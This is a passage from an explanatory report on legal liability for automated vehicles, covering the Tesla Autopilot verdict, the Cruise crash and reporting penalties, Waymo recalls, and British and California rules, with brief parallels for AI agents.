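To set percentages, the jury had to make an awkward comparison between McGee's behavior and the condition of Tesla's car. Tesla's liability, at least on paper, did not depend on how careful its engineers had been. When the California Supreme Court first allowed this kind of comparison, in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), it acknowledged the objection that one cannot compare apples and oranges. It went ahead because it considered the alternatives worse. Either the carmaker would pay for the whole loss, including the part caused by the user's carelessness, or a careless user would recover nothing.

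In practice, juries compare responsibility for the harm. American legal guidance suggests that they consider how risky each party's conduct was, what each knew about the danger, and how closely the conduct was connected to the injury. McGee's conduct was clearly more closely connected to the injury than Tesla's, since he could have braked in the final seconds and Tesla's staff could not. The two differed less in what they knew. McGee knew he had to watch the road, and Tesla knew that some drivers, including him, were not watching it.

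No formula turns these considerations into 67 and 33. Juries do not explain their figures, and another jury might have chosen 80 and 20. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensation, so two reasonable juries could differ by more than $15 million on the same evidence. An insurer with thousands of cases can tolerate that uncertainty because high and low awards average out, but a young company facing its first large claim cannot rely on averaging.

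### What the logs and the marketing added

In an ordinary crash, evidence of the driver's attention usually comes from people's memories. Here the car had recorded McGee's speed, his pressure on the accelerator, the warnings he received and what its sensors detected. The logs helped both sides, since they showed that he had overridden the speed limit and that he had a history of strikeouts.

Logs also give the company that holds them an advantage. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data after the crash. Tesla denies this and says in its motion that Judge Bloom had found no bad faith. But two months after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case, according to Electrek.

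The accusation may still help Tesla on appeal. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard days of testimony about it. Cummings then told the press she thought the jury had awarded the $200 million because of a cover-up. If she is right, the jury punished Tesla for conduct the judge had ruled irrelevant to punitive damages.

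The marketing evidence was about what drivers expected. Tesla told viewers of a promotional video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2016, chief executive Elon Musk claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims. A misrepresentation claim fails without such evidence because it requires the injured person to have relied on a false statement, and Bloom dismissed that claim before trial. A design claim can still succeed because the consumer test concerns ordinary buyers, not McGee in particular. Tesla objected that many of Musk's statements were about future cars and that he had also said Autopilot did not account for stop signs.

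### Levels 2, 3 and 4

Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which Kessler used. The likely defendant depends on the level of automation.

| Level | What the software does | What the person must do | Likely main defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and respond to hazards at all times | The driver, and the maker too if the design or warnings were defective |
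| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system asks | The maker while the software drives, the driver after ignoring a request to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something fails | Nothing while the software drives | The maker or the company that runs the fleet |

The last column is a forecast because the scale is an engineering standard and does not assign legal liability. *Benavides* shows how far a Level 2 label protects a manufacturer. Tesla relied heavily on the Society's guidance that a Level 2 driver decides when and where to use the system. The jury evidently accepted that McGee was more responsible, as Kessler's reading of the levels would predict, but not that his duty removed Tesla's.

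A company that wants its customers to be the defendants therefore can't just call its product Level 2. It also has to build and advertise the product so that drivers keep watching the road.

### An AI product with a careless user

In civil law, a driver and a manufacturer can both be liable for the same harm, and so can a user and a developer. In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. The instructions require a pharmacist to check every renewal, but the developer advertises that the agent "runs itself". For months, the developer's logs record the pharmacist approving each renewal in under two seconds. Then the agent doubles a dose and a patient's kidneys fail.

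The pharmacist was careless, and the clinic is normally liable for its employee's carelessness. But the patient's lawyer could also argue that the developer should have slowed the approvals down, or blocked renewals of drugs it had never tested the agent on, the equivalent of a geofence. The developer's terms of service would be a weak defence against the patient, who never agreed to them. Benavides Leon and Angulo were in the same position. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes their case as the first of these Autopilot cases in which the victim was a third party.

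One legal obstacle is that American courts have not settled whether AI software is a "product". In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, but that was an early ruling in one case. It is also harder to compare an AI product with the state of the art at the time of an accident. Tesla's lawyers could compare the Model S with other 2019 cars. AI products change so fast that a jury sitting six years after an accident, as the Benavides jury did, would have to reconstruct what careful developers were doing in a particular month.

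The case also came close to meeting all six road conditions. Everyone knew who had been driving, and he admitted what he had done. There was one crash with two victims, and jurors did not need an expert to understand the danger of reaching for a phone at 62 miles an hour. Tesla could pay a judgment that would have ruined almost any driver. Even so, the plaintiffs spent four years in court before getting a verdict. If an AI agent had slightly harmed 10,000 people, few would have had a claim worth that effort. The software in McGee's car was also in many others, a problem that the Cruise crash in San Francisco shows more clearly.

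### Should a safer machine face only negligence?

In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes a rule more favourable to makers. Under his rule, a supplier that can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. Courts would examine the machine's actions, as they would a human driver's, rather than its design. Abbott worries that strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

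Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and are careless in 60 of those cases, while software injures 70 over the same distance. Under negligence, the drivers and their insurers compensate 60 people, but a supplier under strict liability compensates all 70, even though its software is safer. Abbott would correct this by making the supplier pay only where a reasonable person would have avoided the injury. Once machines are safer than people, he would also judge human drivers by the machine's standard.

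The bias Abbott describes is real, but a legislature could remove it without lowering the supplier's bill. It could make motorists pay regardless of fault, roughly as Germany does with vehicle keepers. If a reasonable person would have avoided 30 of the software's 70 injuries, Abbott's rule leaves the other 40 people without compensation. If motorists were liable regardless of fault, human drivers would pay for 100 injuries and the software's supplier for 70, so the safer option would be cheaper and those 40 people would be compensated. The bias may also be smaller than Abbott assumes, because claims over a product's design already resemble negligence claims.

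His rule would also require a reliable way to show that a machine is safer. Tesla published a report suggesting that cars on Autopilot crashed far less often than others, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said it misrepresented the true rates. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because Autopilot is meant mainly for highways, where driving is safer for everyone. Level 2 software also never drives alone, so its safety record depends partly on the people supervising it.

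A negligence test would not always help the manufacturer, either. A person who saw a stop sign and a parked car ahead and kept going would plainly be negligent. If a court had judged Autopilot by that standard, it might have assigned Tesla more than a third of the fault. Tesla would reply that the car detected the Tahoe only through software that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

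## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco: one software driver in every car

In October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Because the same software drove all of Cruise's taxis, California's regulators had to consider the whole fleet. The Miami jury could ignore the other cars that ran the same software as McGee's, because it was compensating the victims of one crash.

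### A human driver hit her first

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both crossed the junction. On the far side, a woman crossing against the pedestrian signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking. She tumbled over its roof into the path of the Cruise car, which ran her over less than a second after she landed.

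The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Then it moved off with the woman underneath, reached nearly 8 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled, and police called that driver "most at fault" in their report.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did.

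Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. That is plausible, because she landed only 0.8 seconds before the car hit her, and drivers usually need about 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard. But the car had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and it sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 miles an hour after the Nissan hit her. It began braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent found that the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane contributed to the crash.

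### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after the most serious collisions and to pull over after others. Pulling over usually makes sense because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard.

The software selected between these responses by checking where nearby objects had been just before the impact. The woman was lying so low that the car's lidar, which detects objects with laser light, could pick up only her raised leg. The software had lost track of her position and wrongly determined that the car had hit something with its side, so it directed the car to pull over.

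The second error was in the car's digital map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and was allowed to stop there, but the mislabelling made the software keep looking for somewhere else to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

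Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The criticism is fair, although the human driver who hit the woman first also left without checking.

### One permit for the whole fleet

If a human driver had dragged the woman, California could have suspended that person's licence and let everyone else keep driving. But taking one Cruise car off the road would have achieved almost nothing. Exponent found no broken part or malfunction in the car that could have contributed to the crash, so any other Cruise car in the same position would probably have done the same thing.

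On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers the recall of the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The report dates the affected software from October 2021, so cars may have carried the fault for two years before anyone noticed it.

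Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need at least 770 years to cover that distance, so a weakness this rare in one human driver would hardly matter. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would cover the same distance in 5 to 50 weeks.

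Cruise said the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. The company had already installed it in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the rest before they returned to the road. NHTSA cited this recall when it closed its investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians.

### What Cruise told the authorities

The crash only partly explains why regulators treated Cruise so severely. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed NHTSA and the DMV later that day.

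In those briefings, Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise did show the full video to San Francisco's police and fire departments and discussed the dragging with them.

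NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars within a day and again on the tenth day, and its form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October, and did not describe it in one until 3 November. By then NHTSA had had the full video for a month.

The consequences for Cruise came from several authorities over more than a year.

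| Date | Consequence | For the crash or the reporting | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits | Both | None |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 driverless systems | The crash | None |
| By June 2024 | Settlement with the injured woman | The crash | $8 million |
| June 2024 | State penalty | The reporting | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Consent order with NHTSA | The reporting | $1.5 million |
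| November 2024 | Federal criminal charge | The reporting | $500,000 |

The suspension belongs in both categories because the DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The settlement figure comes from SFist (2024). All of the roughly $2.1 million in penalties was for information Cruise had failed to disclose.

The state penalty came from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services. Cruise first offered $75,000. In a ruling, the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details. Cruise agreed to pay the total of $112,500, which was the most the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

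None of these penalties was large for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permits hurt it far more. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent (Koopman, 2024). In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Why a false report is easier to prosecute

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge named no individual employee. Under the agreement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted the offence, paid the fine and accepted three years of reporting to prosecutors, who can revive the case if the company breaks the terms.

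The reporting offense was much easier to prove than a crime based on the crash would have been. Prosecutors had a form with a specific question, Cruise's incomplete answer, and messages showing what employees knew when they gave it. In a crash-based case, they would have had to find an engineer whose design decision was bad enough to be criminal and separate the injuries Cruise caused from those the Nissan caused. The case against Cruise was also easier because the incomplete report served the company's interests, while Vasquez's inattention had not served Uber's.

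Boeing, too, was charged over what it told its regulator, not over the deaths. Companies seem easiest to prosecute when they had a clear duty to tell the government something and didn't. That makes reporting duties more valuable than they look, but it also leaves a large gap, because if Cruise had described the dragging accurately on 3 October, there would have been no basis for this charge even though the woman's injuries were the same.

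There is some doubt about how far Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise employees had tried to hide the dragging, and a jury might have hesitated to convict a company that had sent the regulator the full video on the same day. But the firm interviewed only people on Cruise's side, and its clients included General Motors. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed in comments published by Stanford that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024). Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence of intent, though companies sometimes admit a charge because a trial would cost them more.

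The nearest equivalent for AI developers is California's SB 53, which requires them to report critical safety incidents and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But its penalties are civil, so a developer that behaved as Cruise did would not commit a crime under SB 53 itself.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation because, given that incident and Waymo's mileage, it thought similar earlier incidents were very likely. This inference would be unfair to human drivers, but it was reasonable for cars that share their software, and there had in fact been earlier incidents.

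Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a single software release. Waymo had programmed its cars to get out of the way of certain vehicles, including buses. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but knew of no collisions.

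Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Ordinary recalls take longer because owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could update them itself. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has similar control, but one that has published a model for anyone to download cannot make users replace their copies.

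The correction does not seem to have worked well enough. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating others from January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had finished the repair.

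Waymo said in 2025 that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true even if incidents continued, because human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally. A person with 12 citations in seven weeks would have trouble keeping a licence, whatever the average driver did, but comparing Waymo with one person is unfair because its cars drive far more in a week than anyone does in a lifetime. Regulators need a rate, such as violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus.

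### Floods, freeways and injuries in 2026

Waymo announced four more recalls in 2026.

| Reported | Fault | Vehicles | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where the cars could drive |
| July | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software in the whole fleet by 29 June |
| November | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet, and no freeway driving meanwhile |
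| November | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, finished on 6 November |

The May recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The figure for the recall's size comes from an NHTSA letter.

The freeway recalls are clearer examples of a shared fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. If seven human drivers had done that in one day, investigators would have looked for something confusing about the cones. Because the same software was driving all seven cars, they had to consider whether it had made the same mistake seven times.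 Both incidents are small examples of correlated losses, although nobody appears to have been hurt.

Waymo changed the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country. No collisions occurred in the closed lanes. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall over hand signals followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer until something blocked its view of the officer.

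California responded more mildly than in 2023 and let Waymo keep driving on city streets. A regulator can restrict a software driver to the conditions it handles well and be fairly confident that the restriction will take effect in every car.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation. On 7 August, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). As in the San Francisco crash, a human driver had hit the victim first.

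### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It gets figures like this by comparing its cars' crashes with its own estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The estimate involves some judgement, but people rarely fail to report serious crashes, so errors in the human figures are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

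Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo helped write that study too. Still, its cars are very likely considerably safer than the average driver on the city streets where they have done most of their driving.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, who would be involved in roughly one fatal crash a year if they drove two million miles a week. The Dallas death would count against Waymo in such a comparison, although it is very little evidence of how Waymo's cars drive.

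A more serious objection is that the next update could make every car worse at once, which is how the school bus fault arrived. But an update would have to be extremely bad to cancel out the benefit. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over the distance that Waymo's fleet covers, and Waymo has 5. A faulty update would have to cause 95 extra crashes to cancel out the year's benefit. The fleet would normally have about 0.2 crashes in two weeks, so an update that did this in two weeks would have to make the fleet about 500 times as dangerous. If nobody corrected the fault for a year, 20 times as dangerous would be enough.

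The safety of a shared driver therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices a fault and whether its correction works. Waymo took eight weeks after the first known school bus incident to finish installing a correction, and NHTSA was still asking a year later whether it had worked. Passing a school bus or driving through a construction zone usually doesn't end in a crash, so crash rates give little warning of such problems, and regulators also need reports of these near misses.

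If Waymo's figures are right, the freeway ban also makes some of its passengers less safe, because they will now travel with human drivers instead. California had a decent reason to accept that risk. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its good record comes from slower streets, where there are fewer road crews working behind a line of cones.

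## Traffic law without a human driver: Britain's 2024 Act and California's rules

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi that had allegedly made an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, so they could only contact the company (Claycord, 2026). Traffic law deters drivers with fines, points and the loss of a licence, none of which deters software. Britain and California have changed their rules so that a company is responsible for how a driverless car behaves. Britain's changes go much further, but most of them were apparently not yet in force in December 2026.

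### Permission to drive without a human

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car is autonomous if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so Parliament accepted that these cars will sometimes break them.

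This test excludes cars that need someone to watch them, such as those with Level 2 systems like Tesla's Autopilot. It also excludes test cars with safety drivers, so the Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez from prosecution.

An authorisation can cover every car of a type, but only for the features, places and conditions it specifies, such as motorways in daylight. The required level of safety depends on a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must write and Parliament must approve. The statement must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer with the cars than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

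Both aims concern overall safety, so a car could meet them and still occasionally do something no careful driver would do, such as driving off with a pedestrian underneath. The Act deals with individual mistakes separately.

### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. It will probably be the carmaker or software developer. It must be of good repute, financially sound and listed on a public register. If nobody in the car is in a position to take control, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. Sending a car out without either a driver or such an operator will be a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

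When a self-driving car does something that would be an offence if a person were driving, the Act calls this a "traffic infraction". The transport secretary can then order the company to fix the fault, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, which regulations may tie to its turnover. One infraction is also enough to justify suspending the authorisation, and the transport secretary can suspend it on suspicion while officials investigate.

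Officials must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This works in Britain because speeding, running a red light and even dangerous driving are offences whatever the driver was thinking. It would not work for the endangerment charge that Vasquez admitted, which requires proof of recklessness.

The longest prison terms that these companies and their staff face are for concealing danger. A company commits a crime if it gives the transport secretary misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. The prosecution need not prove intent to deceive, which prosecutors alleged in the Cruise case. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind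 of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Since a company cannot go to prison, the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require the company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, the nominee is also guilty unless they can prove due diligence. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

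A nominee at Uber would have had a strong personal reason to put together what different engineers and managers knew. But the Act does not require the nominee to be senior. Unless the regulations do, a company could appoint somebody with little power to get answers, who would become a new moral crumple zone.

### The person in the seat

The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the car ready to take over. While the software is driving, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, but still has other duties. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British road safety group PACTS, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control when the car signals.

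The immunity ends if the car demands that the person take over and the time allowed runs out. The demand must be noticeable to anyone who might lawfully be in the seat, including disabled people. It must also leave enough time to prepare, whereas Vasquez got an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with the situation if nobody responds.

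In court, a person who claims the immunity has to prove that the software was driving. They will often need data from the company, which may prefer the court to blame the user.

### The insurer pays first

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires insurers to compensate people injured in accidents that an insured car causes while driving itself. The injured people do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, although their own carelessness can reduce the award.

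The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. It usually has to prove that the car was defective, which the victim did not have to do. A software defect is still hard to prove, but the 2018 Act moves that task from an injured person to an insurer, which has lawyers, engineers and perhaps a hundred similar claims. If the insurer cannot recover the money, motorists pay for the claim through their premiums.

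The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unlike a driver who causes an ordinary crash. They get nothing if the accident was entirely their fault for letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. An owner who skips a software update that is obviously critical to safety may have to repay the insurer, if the policy provides for it.

The law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that road users will have a second source of compensation through orders made by the transport secretary. These orders can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance", such as when a robotaxi blocks a street for an hour, which would rarely be worth a lawsuit.

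### One crash under both Acts

Suppose the whole 2024 Act is in force. A woman reads a magazine while her car drives itself through heavy rain on a dual carriageway near Leeds, as its authorisation allows. The car hits and kills a man standing beside his broken-down van, and his family loses £800,000. The responsible company is the software's developer. Its tests had shown that the car often failed to detect people in heavy spray, but it left those results out of a required safety report.

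The family claims £800,000 from the car's insurer and has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the death, which the car's logs should settle. The insurer pays, then sues the developer over the defect and uses the test results as evidence.

The woman has committed no driving offence. A person who drove as the car did would probably have been guilty of careless driving, so the car has committed an infraction, and the transport secretary can suspend every car of that type.

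Prosecutors can also charge the developer with the 14-year offence, because the man died in the kind of incident the missing results warned about. They do not have to prove that officials would have refused authorisation if they had seen the results. The nominee is guilty of the five-year offence unless they have a due diligence defence, and apparently of the 14-year offence as well, since it applies to anyone who has committed the five-year offence.

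Prosecutors can also charge an organisation under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 if the way it runs its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. They can combine the failures of several managers without showing that any one of them was guilty alone, which would have helped against a company like Uber. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

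If the developer had reported its results honestly and still received authorisation, the information offences would not apply. This is the same gap as in the Cruise case, but smaller, because British officials would have had a chance to refuse authorisation before anyone died.

The woman's own position depends on what she did.

| What she did | Her position under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Read a magazine while the software drove | Not liable for how the car drove |
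| Ignored a demand to take over until time ran out | Liable as the driver, unless the car failed to cope safely as required |
| Sat in the driver's seat drunk | Liable for drink-driving, because she still counts as the driver |
| Switched on self-driving with obviously dangerous tyres | Guilty of a new offence, with a maximum of life imprisonment if the tyres cause a death |
| Tampered with the car so it would drive itself somewhere unauthorised | Loses her immunity |

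### What is in force in December 2026

The 2018 Act is in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). But it applies only to cars the government has listed as able to drive themselves, and no car appears to be on the list yet.

Only parts of the 2024 Act are in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that tampering with self-driving software has been an offence since 1 January 2026. Since 15 May, the government has been able to grant permits for driverless taxi and bus services. Permits can last five years, although those for the first pilots will last about 12 to 18 months. The government has not yet brought in the civil penalties for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert, so its main control is presumably the permit itself.

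The rules on authorisation, infractions, user immunity and safety information were still not in force in the middle of the year, and nothing suggests that they have taken effect since. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until the safety statement takes effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft ran until 9 September. Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare, says the government aims to introduce the full system in 2027.

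Restrictions on advertising begin on 7 January 2027. Companies will not be allowed to describe a car to British customers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it, so Tesla could not sell a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A separate offence will cover any business communication, whatever its wording, that is likely to make people think a car can safely drive itself when the government has not approved it to do so.

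*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences, not the new permits. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. For now, the service uses much the same arrangement as the one that failed in Tempe.

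A fully driverless service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) finds that no such service has yet launched in Europe. The committee doubts that safety figures from American cities will hold on London's complicated streets.

### California sends the notice to the manufacturer

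California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can now issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The bill's author, Phil Ting, said it would treat these cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". A human driver would receive a fine and perhaps points, but Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports that the bill sets no specific punishment for a notice. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, however, describes the consequences as mirroring those for human drivers.

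The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Particle.news' *California Will Let Police Ticket Driverless Cars Starting July 1* gives the deadline as 72 hours. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the DMV said it would investigate and decide what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

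The lack of a fine matters less because the DMV can suspend permits, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. The DMV already had that power, but the notices add information from people outside the company. Cruise could leave the dragging out of its reports, but a police officer who sees an illegal turn now has an official way to record it.

News outlets do not appear to have reported a first notice by early December, though police may well have issued some. The freeway ban on Waymo is a clearer test of the permit power. The DMV imposed it on 11 November, after three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another seemed to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*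 (Paoletto, 2026) adds that Waymo must prove its cars can handle emergency scenes as well as construction zones.

California's new regulations also set conditions for getting a permit. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase. Waymo's fleet drove that far about every four hours in 2025, so the mileage requirement can only reveal very bad software. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

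### How much of the vehicle code failed

The rules of the road still apply when software drives. A Waymo must stop at a red light like any other car, and Britain's definition of an infraction uses the existing traffic offences. But enforcement failed because it relied on a person who could pay a fine, lose a licence or go to prison.

Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of a self-driving system as its operator under traffic rules, so police can ticket the owner. Waymo's school bus citations show that a company can receive tickets, but also that a ticket does not correct the software. Britain and California went much further than Texas. They require approval in advance, make a named company responsible for the software, and require that company to keep reporting problems.

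Approval in advance takes time. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and more than two years later no car has an authorisation, while Waymo operates in 15 American cities. If driverless cars covered 1 percent of Britain's traffic with 80 percent fewer deaths, they would save about 13 of the roughly 1,600 people who die on its roads each year. That is a serious loss, but small enough to justify spending a year or two getting the rules right. It would grow quickly if driverless cars became common elsewhere while Britain was still waiting.

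Nobody knows whether the British system works, because no authorised car has yet committed an infraction and no company has faced the new charges. The Act is good evidence that legislators thought ordinary traffic law was inadequate, but not that they have found the right replacement. There is a little more evidence from California, where the DMV restricted Waymo within days of the November incidents, but only after the first correction had failed.

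### Which parts would work for an AI agent

AI agents are harder to trace than cars. A car is a physical object with a number plate, and under the 2024 Act an officer will be able to seize one partly to find out which company is responsible for it. A general-purpose AI agent can run under thousands of customers' accounts, and if its developer has published the model, anyone can run a copy privately. A law could require agents to carry identifiers, and reputable companies would comply, but someone who wanted to hide an agent could remove its identifier. Compulsory insurance is also harder for agents, because the insurer of a general-purpose agent might not know whether it was booking restaurants or moving money, whereas a motor insurer knows roughly how many cars it covers and how far they go.

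To grant permission, a regulator also needs to know where a system will operate. California could ban Waymo from freeways because freeways are clearly defined. The equivalent for an agent would be a list of approved tasks. This is feasible for the agent that renews prescriptions, and regulators already approve some medical software for specific uses. It suits a general-purpose agent badly, because customers buy one to use on tasks they choose themselves. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could still block a dangerous category of tasks in every copy at once, so the power to suspend permission would partly carry over to agents.

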